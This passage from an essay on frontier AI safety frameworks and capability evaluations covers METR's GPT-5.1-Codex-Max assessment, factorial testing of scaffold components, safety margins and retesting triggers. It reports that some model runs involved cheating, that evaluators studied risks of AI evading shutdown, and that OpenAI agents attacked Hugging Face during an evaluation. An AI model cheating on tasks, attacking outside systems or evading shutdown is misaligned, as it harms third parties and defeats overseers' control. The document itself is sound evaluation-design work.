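Company frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can comply with the EU act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California makes large developers publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it isn't clear what would count as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier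 Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

Where the law holds a company to its own framework, a company that has promised nothing about scaffolds or token budgets is unlikely to breach that framework by testing with inadequate ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to gaps in the science.

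### How outside evaluators handle their assumptions

The UK institute's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. They choose a suitable baseline, run a small pilot, look for serious faults in the scaffold and record techniques that didn't work. Recording these failures would help with the lack of published null results, at least within the institute.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, comes closest to what Barnett and Thiergart propose. METR listed the assumptions behind its conclusion alongside what OpenAI had told it. One assumption was that METR's results matched what OpenAI's own researchers knew. To support it, OpenAI asserted that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to "drastically improve performance". OpenAI also asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

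METR had not checked these assertions and reported that it was taking them as true. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. The list is still useful because it shows readers which parts of the conclusion depend on trusting OpenAI. But the word "drastically" means OpenAI could have withheld a technique that added 10 points without contradicting the statement.

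METR tested several components itself. It estimated that the model could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes. Using OpenAI's Codex scaffold reduced the estimate to under an hour. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model had cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the trend forward with pessimistic assumptions, which gave a worst case of about 13 hours for April 2026. It judged that even an estimate of 20 hours would be too low for the dangers it was studying, such as an AI system that could support itself and evade shutdown. None of the changes it tested brought the estimate close to 20 hours. But METR varied the components separately, and it warned that an algorithmic breakthrough could invalidate the projection.

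### Testing components together

Checking components more thoroughly takes time and money, but evaluators can limit both by starting with an inventory. For each component, they write down what the test used, what the relevant actor could use, and why they think the difference doesn't matter. An entry for specialist tools might record that the agents had none, that an attacker could download them free, and that nobody has tested whether they would help, so evaluators would add them to the list for testing. The entry for temperature might cite earlier runs in which changing it made little difference.

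Suppose five components remain: specialist tools, a better scaffold, a larger budget, fine-tuning and retrieval. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁵, or 32, configurations. At $10 a run, which is roughly what AISI paid with a cap of 50 million tokens, running 100 tasks three times each costs $3,000 per configuration.

| Design | Configurations | Cost | What evaluators can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
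| Everything on | 1 | $3,000 | Gains hidden because one component interferes with another |
| Baseline, then one component at a time | 6 | $18,000 | All interactions |
| Baseline, single components and pairs | 16 | $48,000 | Gains that need three or more components |
| Half-fraction | 16 | $48,000 | Interactions among three or more components |
| All combinations | 32 | $96,000 | Components outside the five, and settings between on and off |

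A half-fraction is a standard statistical design that uses half of the configurations, chosen so that every component is on in half of the runs. One version uses every configuration with an odd number of components on. Five of these have one component on, ten have three, and one has all five. The 16 results are just enough to estimate 16 quantities, which are the overall average, the effects of the five components and the ten interactions between pairs.

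Nothing is left over for estimating interactions among three or more components, so evaluators have to assume that these are negligible, which is another inertness assumption. In this design, they can't distinguish the interaction between tools and budget from the three-way interaction among scaffold, fine-tuning and retrieval. If the assumption is false, they might credit the tools and the budget with a gain that came from the other three.

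In return, the half-fraction gives much more precise estimates than adding one component at a time. Each component's average effect comes from comparing 2,400 runs that have it with 2,400 that don't, instead of 300 with 300. If the runs are independent and succeed about half the time, the standard error of the effect falls from about 4.1 percentage points to 1.4. The design would also reveal the effect in the invented case where a debugger and a larger budget mattered only together.

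For a decision about safety, the highest score matters more than the average effects. If any configuration passes the threshold, the premise about components is false, and the evaluators don't need to know which component was responsible. So they can start with every component on. If that score is far below the threshold, they can remove each component in turn to check that none was lowering the score, which brings the total to six configurations and $18,000. They need the larger designs mainly when the result is close to the threshold.

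Evaluators can also save money on the budget component. METR gave its agents up to 32 million tokens, then calculated the score at every smaller budget from the same runs by counting any run that had not yet finished as a failure. Evaluators could likewise run the 16 combinations of the other four components with the large budget and calculate the small-budget results from those runs. That would give them all 32 results for $48,000, without assuming anything about higher-order interactions. The method does assume that models work the same way whatever their budget. This isn't quite true, since METR's agents got a reminder to submit an answer when their tokens were nearly gone, and some scores rose at that point.

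These figures leave out staff time and fine-tuning, which may well cost more. Even so, $96,000 is less than a tenth of what OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend on computing to misuse gpt-oss. Cost is a weak excuse for a company that trains frontier models to skip the runs. An academic group might have to settle for running everything at once.

Safety is a better reason to hesitate. An agent with every tool, no refusals and a huge budget is the one most likely to do damage if it escapes the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents during an evaluation as one reason for tightening the security of its research environments. Evaluators should secure the sandbox before they test an agent with this setup.

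### Margins and retesting

Once evaluators know which combination works best, they can plot its capability curve to see whether the score is still rising at the highest budget they tested. METR found only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, so a higher cap probably would not have changed its conclusion.

The evaluators then need a margin, with a stated reason for its size. One way to set it is to require

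S + e + u + g × t < θ

Here S is the highest score in any tested configuration and θ is the threshold. The allowance e covers sampling error, and u covers existing components that nobody tested. The last term covers future techniques, where g is the number of points they are expected to add each month and t is the number of months until the company has retested the model and acted on the result.

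Suppose the threshold is 50% and the highest score is 20%. Two standard errors add 8 points. For untested components, the evaluators might allow 14 points, the largest difference that Liu and Han found between working scaffolds. If new techniques add 1 point a month and the company will retest and respond within six months, they add up to 6 points, which brings the total to 48%, just below the threshold. With a highest score of 23%, the total would be 51%, and the company would have to add safeguards, test more components or retest sooner.

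The evidence on past gains is too thin to support precise values for u and g. Writing down estimates still helps, because an outside reviewer can dispute an allowance of 14 points more easily than a general assurance that the company considered uncertainty. Models with released weights are especially hard to judge safe. The developer can never withdraw them, so t has no limit, and if new techniques keep adding points at even a slow, steady rate, the total will eventually pass any threshold. A developer of open models would have to show that the score will level off, and give an upper bound on it.

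A fixed timetable isn't enough for retesting, because a large change can happen the week after a test. Companies could agree in advance to retest when any of these events occurs:

- Somebody publishes a scaffold or technique that raises the same model's score on a related benchmark by more than the allowance u.
- The company gives users something new, such as web access, fine-tuning or the weights themselves.
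- The company learns that somebody has stolen the weights or used the model in a way the evaluation seemed to rule out.
- The price of running the model falls sharply.

OpenAI reapplies its framework after a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as fine-tuning, released weights or major new features. A fall in token prices is easier to overlook, because neither the model nor the product has changed. In the earlier illustration of a model that goes from 5% to 30%, each doubling of the budget added about 5.4 points. If tokens became ten times cheaper, an attacker could afford 3.3 more doublings for the same money, which would add about 18 points if the trend continued. That would exceed the allowance for untested components in the example above.
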